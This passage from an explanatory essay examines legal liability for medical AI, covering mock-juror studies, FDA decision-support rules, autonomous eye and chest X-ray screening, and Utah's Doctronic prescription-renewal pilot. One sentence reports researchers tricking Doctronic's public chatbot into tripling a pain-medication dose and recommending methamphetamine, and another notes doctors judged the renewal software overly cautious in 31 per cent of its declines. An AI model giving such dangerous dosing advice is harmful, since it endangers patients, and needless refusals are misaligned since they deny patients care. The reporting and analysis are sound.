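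The doctor must also tell the patient about a treatment's important risks and alternatives. Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care. If a skin cancer program is known to miss more melanomas on dark skin, a doctor who uses it on a dark-skinned patient may have to say so. Berz thinks this duty may not apply if nobody has tested the program on such patients. That would be an unfortunate rule, because it would give makers and hospitals a reason not to test.

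American law gives the makers of drugs and devices a reason to want a doctor between them and the patient. Under the learned-intermediary rule, a maker that adequately warns the doctor about a product's risks has met its duty to warn, and the doctor must then inform the patient. The rule covers only warnings, so the maker can still be liable for a defective design. It also applies only when a doctor actually makes a judgement. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave an oral polio vaccine to a baby, who then developed polio. The court held that the maker should have made sure a warning reached the parents, since no doctor had weighed the risk for that child.

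*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) applies the rule to software. The rule may protect the developer if a program in a clinic's records system suggests a dose and a doctor reviews it, but it doesn't if a chatbot gives the same advice directly to a patient.

The rule assumes that a doctor can turn a general warning into advice for one patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that this assumption fits generative AI badly, because a developer is better placed than a busy doctor to detect made-up evidence in a language model's output. This seems right, because a doctor who is warned that a drug can damage the kidneys can test the patient's kidneys, but she has no obvious test to do when warned that a program is sometimes confidently wrong. *Beyond Automation* points out that the rule is only an analogy outside the United States.

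### Four cases

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with a sudden, severe headache. Software analyzes his brain scan and reports whether it detects a bleed, and a doctor then makes the diagnosis.

| | The doctor follows the software | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The software is right | He gets the right treatment and has nothing to sue over | He suffers harm, and she must explain why she overruled a correct result |
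| The software is wrong | He suffers harm, and she must explain why she accepted the result | He gets the right treatment and probably never hears about the error |

Malpractice claims arise in only two of the four cases, because an uninjured patient has no claim. A doctor who wrongly overrules the software once gets no credit in court for correcting it every week.

If AI software misses a bleed on a scan and a doctor accepts the result, she is liable if a competent doctor would have seen the bleed or noticed that the scan was too blurred to trust. She is probably not liable if the bleed was so faint that most doctors would have missed it. The patient may then have a claim against the software's maker for a defect, or against the hospital for choosing the software carelessly. If the software correctly detects a bleed and she rejects the result, the same standard applies, but her position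 is weaker because she had a warning.

The standard of care is changing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a transition in which using medical AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor who keeps to the usual method can therefore still defend herself by pointing to custom. Etkin and Joralemon expect this defence to weaken as the tools improve, until failing to consult one could be malpractice. In England, *Bolitho* could lead to the same result. Courts have already questioned doctors who did not use available diagnostic technology when there was a small chance of serious harm.

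Berz argues that better average accuracy creates a duty to use AI only once an institution has validated and endorsed the software and the doctor has enough information to judge its advice for her particular patient. This caution is reasonable, since widely used hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries in research that Berz cites. But once both conditions are met, the software's recommendations would probably work like clinical guidelines. An English doctor may depart from a guideline, but a court will expect her to explain why. She would still make the final decision, but in practice she would have to justify it only when she rejected the software's advice.

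*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a report from September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Good records will matter in such cases. Berz argues that if a hospital fails to keep or disclose information about what its software did, a court may assume that the information would have hurt the hospital's case.

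A doctor may be liable over AI that she has never used. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which about a fifth had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. They suggest that doctors routinely ask patients about such use, because courts may come to consider it negligent not to ask.

### What mock jurors decide

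Lawyers had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, even when it was good. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Each read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the usual dose or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

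Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table arranges both sets of American results by the dose the doctor gave.

| Dose given | 2020, software agreed | 2020, software disagreed | 2023, software agreed | 2023, software disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
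| Usual | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 | 5.16 | 4.74 |

In 2020, a doctor's rating rose by 1.22 points if the software had recommended the dose she gave, whether or not that dose was the usual one. Giving the usual dose raised her rating by only 0.68 points. A doctor who received unusual advice was therefore rated slightly higher if she followed it, contrary to what the lawyers had feared.

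The evidence so far suggests that the incentive to follow AI has weakened, although Tobia and colleagues predicted that it would grow as AI use became more common. By 2023 the software's agreement was worth only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the first study. The second study worded its question a little differently, which may explain some of the drop. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the overall pattern survived.

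They also surveyed people in Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Among 248 German physicians, the software's agreement raised the rating of an unusual dose by about three-quarters of a point. Among 1,358 other German adults, it made almost no difference to the rating. The medical experts German courts rely on may therefore give AI's agreement more weight than the public does.

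Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so they cannot show whether having the software helps or hurts her. A 2025 study in *NEJM AI* included that comparison. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), more than 1,300 participants considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 50 per cent when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI had found the bleed, 73 per cent sided with the patient. The lung cancer case also showed that the radiologist's position was considerably worse when the AI had found what she missed, and that she gained no clear protection when the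 AI had missed it too.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that information about the software's errors helped the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but about a third did if they had been told what share of the scans the AI called clear were not clear. Jurors may have reasoned that a good doctor can miss a bleed if good software sometimes does.

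Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a further experiment, which some of the same researchers published in March 2026. The AI flagged a scan as abnormal, but the radiologist wrongly saw no bleed. Of 282 mock jurors, nearly 75 per cent thought that she had failed in her duty if she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53 per cent if she had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first is sensible because it gives her an opinion that the AI has not influenced, but this patient suffered the same brain damage either way.

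These were short written stories, with no rival experts or jury discussion, and most real claims settle before trial. Still, doctors and hospitals base decisions partly on what they expect a jury to do. Grayson Baird, one of the radiology researchers, told Penn State that the incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests. The threat of a lawsuit may push a doctor to defer to the software, even though the law gives her the final decision.

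### Rules that reserve the decision for a clinician

American device law offers makers of decision-support software an incentive to leave the decision to a professional. Under a 2016 statute, some of this software is not a medical device at all, so it needs no clearance from the FDA. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

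1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

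A program that suggests an antibiotic from the patient's symptoms and history could qualify. The program that analyzes brain scans fails the first criterion, however well it shows the basis for its results, and so does the infusion pump from the earlier sections. A product that fails remains under FDA oversight but is not banned.

The FDA recommends that makers satisfy the fourth criterion by describing in plain language how they developed the software, what data it relies on and how well it performed in studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. If the decision is time-critical, the agency considers the criterion unmet because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack might escape regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours would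 not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA's guidance used to require exempt software to offer a list of options, but the agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. A doctor given a single suggestion can accept it without thinking, because she doesn't have to compare it with others.

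The fourth criterion sensibly treats information and time as conditions of real control. But it concerns what the maker intends, and nobody has to show that doctors review the software's suggestions. In its guidance, the FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their software is usable enough. Clinicians readily accept wrong suggestions, so the FDA should ask for evidence that they catch errors. Without that evidence, exempt software could reach patients with no check by the agency and very little review by the doctor.

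Some states reserve particular decisions for clinicians. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. It does not stop an insurer's software from approving a request by itself. This one-sided rule makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money.

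A human decision offers little protection if the person spends only a second on it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. A regulator could check compliance using the timestamps of the reviews.

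Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and, with the patient's consent, for tasks such as keeping notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make therapeutic decisions. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law gives patients a licensed professional to complain about. It does less for people who cannot find or afford a therapist, many of whom will probably use a general-purpose chatbot that nobody markets as therapy.

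### How far surgical robots have got

Surgeons keep more direct control than most other doctors who use automation. In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Everything else |
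| 1, assistance | Steadies or guides the instruments | Keeps continuous control |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a set task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and watches |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans a task and performs it | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing |

A later review of 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 placed 86 per cent at Level 1 and only 6 per cent at Level 3, the highest level any had reached. Laboratory robots can do more. In 2025 one from Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders, outside the animals' bodies, without a surgeon's help.

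At Level 3, it is fairer to hold a surgeon responsible than a driver. The surgeon approves the robot's plan before the first cut and can take as long as she needs, so she can reasonably answer for a bad plan. A driver may have ten seconds to understand a situation she has not been watching. But if the robot departs from its plan near an artery, the surgeon may have only a moment to stop it. The maker should then answer for any injury unless the surgeon had a real chance to prevent it.

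### When the software is right more often than the doctor

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step simulations in which a human or machine has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

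EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's system was right in 83 per cent of the complex cases. Physicians were right in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

The physicians worked alone, although in a hospital they could have consulted specialists. The study measured diagnoses, not treatment or whether patients recovered, and in a hospital somebody has to examine the patient and notice what matters. These limits probably exaggerate the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another 2026 study, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency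 cases. Much stronger models have since replaced o1.

A doctor who is less accurate than the software can still improve on it, but only if she overrules it at the right times. Take 100 of the very hard cases, and suppose that her chance of being right is 36 per cent whether or not the software is right:

software wrong, doctor right: 17 × 0.36 ≈ 6 cases

software right, doctor wrong: 83 × 0.64 ≈ 53 cases

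If the clinician always acted on her own diagnosis, she would correct the software's mistakes for 6 patients but misdiagnose 53 whom the software had diagnosed correctly. For overruling to do more good than harm, she would have to be almost nine times as likely to overrule the software in one of the 6 cases as in one of the 53. With the scores for the typical emergency cases, she would still need to be about four and a half times as likely.

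The true numbers depend on how much the doctor's mistakes overlap with the software's. If she is usually wrong about the cases the software gets wrong, she would save fewer than 6 patients, but if their mistakes are very different, she could save up to 17. Berz cites some evidence that the mistakes differ. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining humans and AI were more accurate than either alone because humans and AI tended to make different errors. But those groups pooled several opinions rather than giving one doctor a veto.

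The doctor's duty to make the final decision protects patients when she knows something the software does not. She may learn that a man with a headache has been taking his wife's blood thinners, or notice that the scan in his file belongs to somebody else. She also has to find out whether he wants surgery, which a diagnosis cannot settle. The duty protects him much less if it means she should trust her own reading of a scan over a more accurate program's reading of the same scan. It could harm him if she overrules the program out of overconfidence.

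A hospital could let a doctor order an extra test or stop a treatment on her own, but require a colleague's agreement before she dismisses a serious diagnosis made by the software. Like California's rule on denials, this would put the extra check where a mistake does the most harm. It would take time and lead to some unnecessary tests, and it would not suit an emergency in which no colleague is free.

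The hospital should also record every disagreement and later check who was right. If doctors saved 6 patients and harmed 53 by overruling the software, the hospital would have strong grounds to limit their power to do so. If they were mostly right, the records would help defend a doctor sued over the one occasion when she was wrong. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of physicians working independently. The study should show how often the two disagree, and could show which is usually right.

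## Medical systems that act without a clinician's decision

Regulators have let software perform a few narrow tasks without waiting for a clinician's approval. In some American family doctors' offices, a camera and a computer check whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist. Software certified in Europe can report a chest X-ray as normal before any radiologist has looked at it. Utah is testing a system meant to renew prescriptions by itself.

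| | Eye screening | Chest X-rays | Renewals in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the act | The FDA authorised the device, and a clinician orders each test | A certification body approved the device, and a hospital chooses to use it | State officials waived licensing rules, and at first a doctor approves each renewal |
| Who pays for an error | The maker, if it is legally liable and the clinic used the system as intended | The hospital, the maker or a public scheme, depending on the country | Probably the company, but its terms of service have said otherwise |
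| What keeps the task narrow | One disease, in adults without an earlier diagnosis | The software reports only normal images | A fixed list of drugs, with no new drugs or changes of dose |

### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations doctors recommend. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system whose results no clinician has to interpret. Its maker now calls it LumineticsCore, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Pivotal trial results behind the FDA's first ever clearance* (2018). Clinic staff photograph both of the patient's retinas. If the software detects more than mild disease, the patient should see a specialist; otherwise, she should be tested again in a year.

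The evidence comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Abràmoff founded the company, but the trial's design was demanding. The researchers froze the software before the trial and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with a few hours' training took the photographs for the software. Specialist photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

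Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with more than mild disease it detected) was 87.2 per cent, against a target of 85 per cent. Its specificity (the share of the others it cleared) was 90.7 per cent, against a target of 82.5 per cent. If the software had been wrong about all 40 people whose expert grading was incomplete, sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent, below its target. An almost identical version had scored 97 per cent on a laboratory set of images, which is a good reason to test such systems in real clinics.

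About 238 of every 1,000 similar patients would have the disease, so the software would make roughly these errors:

missed: 238 × (1 − 0.872) ≈ 30

needlessly referred: 762 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 71

The 30 people whose disease the software missed go home with false reassurance, and the 71 it wrongly flagged lose an afternoon to an unnecessary appointment. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand found between 33 and 73 per cent of cases against the same grading scale. Without the software, many patients would have no examination at all.

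The authorisation covers only people aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. The software checks only for that disease, and in the trial it gave a negative result for six people whose optic nerves had a feature that can indicate glaucoma. It gave no result for another 33 people because their photographs were too poor. Ten of those 33 had diabetic retinopathy, so a clinic should treat a missing result as a reason for a referral.

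The maker has said it accepts liability for wrong results when a clinic uses the system as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. This is fair to the family doctor, who usually can't read a retinal photograph well enough to catch an error. She is still responsible for her own mistakes, such as forgetting to pass on a referral. The American Medical Association took a similar position in 2019, that developers of autonomous clinical systems are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and must accept it through insurance and in their contracts with users. The argument is sound because only the developer can improve the software, though the association represents doctors, who benefit from such a rule.

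A maker can accept liability without promising to pay every patient whose disease the software misses. The FDA authorised the system knowing that it would miss about one case in eight, so a miss does not by itself prove a defect or negligence, just as a doctor's wrong diagnosis doesn't. A woman who loses the sight in one eye after a false all-clear could be owed nothing, even though the maker accepts liability in principle. A maker that wants to replace a clinician's judgement could offer more, such as a fixed payment to anyone who loses sight after a missed diagnosis. Insurers could price this fairly easily, because the trial measured the error rate.

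### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, identifies chest X-rays that it is highly confident are normal. It reports and signs these off automatically and sends the rest to a radiologist, according to Sectra's product listing, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Oxipit announced in March 2022 that ChestLink had received European certification as a Class IIb medical device. *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a commentary by the consultancy Hardian Health, calls this partial autonomy because the software never diagnoses a disease by itself. It also notes that Oxipit first published the wrong certificate as evidence, although the correct declaration existed.

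Researchers in Denmark tested the software on X-rays from 1,529 patients at hospitals in the Copenhagen region. According to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, specialist chest radiologists judged 429 of the images normal, and the software also classified 120 of those as normal. It could therefore have reported 7.8 per cent of all the examinations without a radiologist. The published study, by Plesner and colleagues (2023), also found that the software wrongly classified 10 of the 1,100 abnormal images as normal, including one with a critical abnormality. Its sensitivity was 99.1 per cent, well above that of the radiologists' original reports. But about 10 of the 130 reports it would have issued by itself, or one in 13, would have been wrong. This proportion was high partly because most of the patients had abnormal X-rays.

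The software should do better in primary care, where more of the images are normal. Oxipit (2022) reported a Finnish study of 10,000 primary care X-rays in which the software had a sensitivity of 99.8 per cent and missed no critical findings. Its specificity was 36.4 per cent, so it would still have sent nearly two-thirds of the normal images to a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* cites Oxipit as saying that the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99 per cent sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. At that sensitivity it must have missed some abnormalities, so the claim of no clinically relevant errors depends on who decided which misses were relevant.

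Certification shows that a product meets the rules for devices, but national law determines who may practise medicine, so a hospital using certified software may still not be allowed to send out reports that no human has signed. A 2013 European Union directive on radiation safety requires every medical X-ray to take place under the clinical responsibility of a doctor or another entitled professional, which includes evaluating the result. The directive doesn't require a signature on each report, so a hospital might comply by making one radiologist responsible for all the reports the software issues. But a national regulator could reasonably decide that an image has not been evaluated if no person has looked at it. British regulations assign the evaluation to a person the employer has authorised, so a report that no human has signed would probably be unlawful in Britain.

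A radiologist who took on this role could fairly be held responsible for the confidence threshold and for checking a sample of the reports, but not for missing a tumour on an image that the hospital had arranged for her not to see.

Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* presents certification as ensuring the "traceability and accountability" of results, but certification does not provide compensation for injured patients. Denmark and Finland have schemes that compensate many of them without proof of negligence. Denmark's test is broadly whether an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. A patient could therefore probably claim for a missed tumour that a good chest radiologist would have spotted, whether a human or a machine had read the image. In most other countries, she would have to sue the hospital or the system's maker.

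### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has a regulatory sandbox, which lets a state office temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the state launched a pilot with the telehealth company Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

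To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a pharmacy database and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the software to renew only 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The software may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled drugs, which need a practitioner's own signature under federal rules.

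Doctors gradually withdraw from the decision. They approve every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, review every renewal afterwards for the next 1,000, and then review 5 to 10 per cent each month. The agreement counts patients across all the drugs together, although some early news reports said that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

A doctor's name can appear on a prescription renewal even if she did not make the decision. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided she relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient. It would be unfair to discipline her for a renewal she never saw, but a pharmacist normally takes the name on a prescription to mean that this person judged the drug suitable. The agreement partly deals with this by requiring Doctronic to tell pharmacists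 that a renewal came from AI, though naming the company as the prescriber would be more honest.

The state also waived its rules against unlicensed practice, but it cannot waive federal law, which allows pharmacists to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". The FDA also regulates software that counts as a medical device. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the state is the only regulator actively checking the system.

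### Who would pay for a wrong renewal

If the software renews a blood thinner for a man whose kidneys have deteriorated, and he has a serious bleed, the agreement leaves his legal remedies intact, so he can sue Doctronic and perhaps the named doctor. Politico reported in January that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy that covered the AI as if it were a doctor. The agreement does not require such a policy, only that the company have adequate financial resources. Under the agreement, Doctronic must also cover the state's losses if somebody sues the state.

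Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) pointed out in March that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. This undermines the insurance, because a liability policy pays only what the insured company owes. If the disclaimer were valid, the insurer might owe the patient nothing. American courts are often hostile to such terms in medicine. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission. A Utah court might well do the same, but an injured patient shouldn't have to defeat the disclaimer in court before being compensated.

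Utah seems to have noticed the problem. Its slides for the medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, list changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot, but do not give the new wording.

The man would also need records, but the agreement excuses the software from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision for review, and the state can inspect the log, but it would be of limited use to the man if he could not get a copy. The state's slides also mention better requirements for electronic records, which may help.

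### The licensing board's call for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), whose doctors learned of the pilot from the news, complained in a letter of 20 April that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes the board's concern that patients could stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" without contact with a doctor. Stanford Law School makes the related point that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. Reviewing each renewal separately would not detect this harm, because every renewal could be reasonable even if nobody noticed that the patient's blood pressure was rising. The agreement does limit how many times a patient can renew a drug without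 seeing a clinician.

Axios also reported that security researchers had tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The renewal system has separate safeguards, and neither trick would work on it if code outside the language model blocks any drug or dose that differs from the existing prescription.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated the day after the board's letter, argued that the system was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal. This defended the first phase well, but the board worried mainly about what would happen when that review stopped. The response also offered the board a part in evaluating the data, and the state later formed a joint working group with the board.

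In August the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the state's published results for the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases.

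The 97 per cent agreement rate is inflated because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the rate but never lower it. A fair test would also give a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. According to Hooper Lundy, the state reports that Doctronic, in its own case-by-case analyses, rated the risk from the disagreements as ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate".

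Doctors thought the software was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases they reviewed in which it had declined to renew a prescription. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but the doctors' earlier reviews would apply to a different version of the software. The eye-screening company avoided this problem by freezing its software before the trial. Utah could require a new round of advance reviews after any substantial change.

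### How much 250 reviews can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in 250 independent cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

Serious errors could therefore occur in about 1.2 per cent of renewals, or roughly 120 in every 10,000, even though the reviews found none. A rate that high is unlikely, but 250 reviews are too few to rule it out.

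This calculation also favours the software because it assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, which is consistent with some experiments on automation bias, the limit would be about 2.4 per cent. The calculation also treats all 192 drugs alike, although they fall into nine classes and range from vitamin E to blood thinners. If the 250 reviews were spread evenly, each class would have about 28, and finding no serious errors for blood thinners would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 10 per cent. Checking 250 renewals in each class, as the early reports described, would have lowered the limit to 1.2 per cent for every class.

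If doctors reviewed another 1,000 renewals in the second phase and still found no serious errors, the overall limit would fall to about 0.24 per cent. But they would review these renewals after the software had sent them to a pharmacy, so a serious error could reach a patient before a doctor caught it.

In the third phase, most errors would go unseen. Suppose the software made ten serious errors in 10,000 renewals one month and doctors reviewed a random 10 per cent. The chance that they would miss all ten is

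0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With a 5 per cent sample, it would be about 0.60. Sampling can show that a system is steadily getting worse, but it does little for a patient whose renewal was wrong. It would be better to review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and very few vitamin renewals.

Doctronic's application to the state cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2 per cent of the time, differing in 4 cases. The diagnoses matched in only 81 per cent, but treatment for many minor illnesses is much the same whatever the exact diagnosis. Agreement also doesn't prove that either the system or the clinician was right. The cases were not renewals, and treating a sore throat is a different problem from renewing a heart drug that a patient has taken for six years. When doctors reviewed actual renewals in Utah, they initially agreed with the system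 91 per cent of the time.

### First prescriptions for acne

In the autumn of 2026, Utah also let software issue first prescriptions. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), an app from Nolla Health can prescribe creams and other topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. It uses photographs and structured questions to choose from a set of approved treatments, and it cannot prescribe pills.

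For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. By the earlier method, a serious error rate of up to about 3 per cent would still be plausible after 100 reviews that found no serious errors. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams than for heart drugs, because most mistakes with the creams would cause only irritation or delay. But some topical acne drugs are unsafe in pregnancy, so the questions still matter.

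Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations. ASCO AI in Oncology also quotes Sara Gerke, a law professor, who asks whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe.

Since the dispute over Doctronic, Utah has been bringing in outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The state has also approved a second company to renew prescriptions and another to design pelvic floor therapy, though neither had started by early October. In its slides, the state asks the licensing board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

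### Limits, referrals and company promises

All these systems have narrow tasks, but some are narrower than others. The eye test answers one question, and a trial of 819 people could measure how often it was wrong. Renewing prescriptions for 192 drugs involves many different judgements, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. A company will usually want to widen its product's task, so somebody outside the company needs to control the limits. In Utah, the software may renew only listed drugs, and the company needs the state's written consent to change its safety protocol.

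The systems also refer doubtful cases to a human. This works well for a blurred photograph or two conflicting prescriptions, because the software can detect the problem. It does not help when the software makes an error with high confidence, as it did with the ten abnormal X-rays in Denmark. Oxipit set the confidence threshold so high that ChestLink cleared barely a quarter of the normal images in the Danish study. A lower threshold would save hospitals more money but let more disease through, so regulators should treat any change to the threshold as a change to the product.

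Each company claims in some way to stand behind its results, but only the maker of the eye test has clearly accepted liability for them. Doctronic can be identified, it reports to the state every month, and the state can end the pilot at any time, so it meets most of the conditions for a company to answer in place of a clinician. The main doubt is whether it would pay for harm to patients. To fix this, Utah could make the waiver require malpractice insurance with a stated minimum and forbid any disclaimer of liability to patients. If Doctronic's stated confidence in its software is justified, meeting these conditions should cost it little.
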